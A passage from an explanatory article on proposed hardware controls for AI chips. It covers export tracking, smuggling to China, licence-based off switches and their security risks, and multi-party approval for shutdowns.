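Gomes replies that controls need not cover every chip at once, and compares them to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, when old equipment stayed in use while new products met stricter standards. The argument is a good one for controls on training, where the newest chips matter most. If the world's capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, today's chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But almost all of today's 13 million chips would still exist, and an attacker needs only a few of them. The ozone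 comparison is weaker here, because replacing half of the old refrigerators halves the damage they do, while replacing half of the old chips would still leave more than enough for every criminal group in the world.

Chinese manufacturers provide another way round American rules, because a company such as Huawei would have no reason to honour a list signed in Washington. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Nvidia says Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled chips, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, but continued smuggling suggests that many buyers still prefer Nvidia's.

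Trade groups say that even mandatory tracking would discourage exports and push customers to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. That fear seems exaggerated for a simple location check, but it is much more reasonable for a chip that might refuse to run the customer's own model. To avoid losing those customers, the United States would need China to adopt the same requirement, and the two governments would have to agree on who signs the models.

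### Off switches and the people who control them

Nvidia has accepted location checks for some customers but has opposed built-in off switches. In August 2025 it argued that such a switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for officials, which the NSA promoted in the 1990s. CNAS, which supports research into hardware controls, agrees that Clipper had severe security and privacy flaws.

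The objection is partly commercial, since customers may avoid a chip that someone else can disable. It is also technically sound, because the licensing system would be a very attractive target for cyberattacks. Attackers who stole the key that signs licences could authorise forbidden uses. They could also keep the system offline until licences ran out, which could leave hospitals and power companies without their AI systems.

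Governments could abuse their legitimate access to the switch. Gomes cites warnings that officials might use hardware controls to shut down inconvenient research or favour certain companies, and that even allies might refuse chips that Washington could switch off. The order that took Fable 5 offline worldwide in June gives foreign buyers a concrete reason to worry.

Proponents answer that a good design needs no secret access. With offline licences, the owner knows in advance how much computation remains, and nobody can suddenly stop the chip remotely. CNAS contrasts Clipper with the security module in iPhones, which protects users while blocking unauthorised software. These designs are an improvement, but whoever issues the licences can still disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, although the owner gets more warning.

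Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown, just as the use of some nuclear weapons requires more than one person's authorisation. Independent auditors would have access to a permanent record of every decision, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. Requiring several signatures makes abuse and theft harder. But if routine licence renewals also needed several signatures, one hostile or absent party could hold up everyone's licences, so it would be safer to require them only for refusals.

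Foster's original 2025 plan would have prevented chips from starting without a valid export licence, according to Reuters, but the Chip Security Act omits this requirement. Foster now intends to propose operating licences for advanced GPUs in 2027, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This could make smuggled chips much less valuable. The check would cover who may use the chip but not which model it runs, so a licensed owner could still run Kimi K3.
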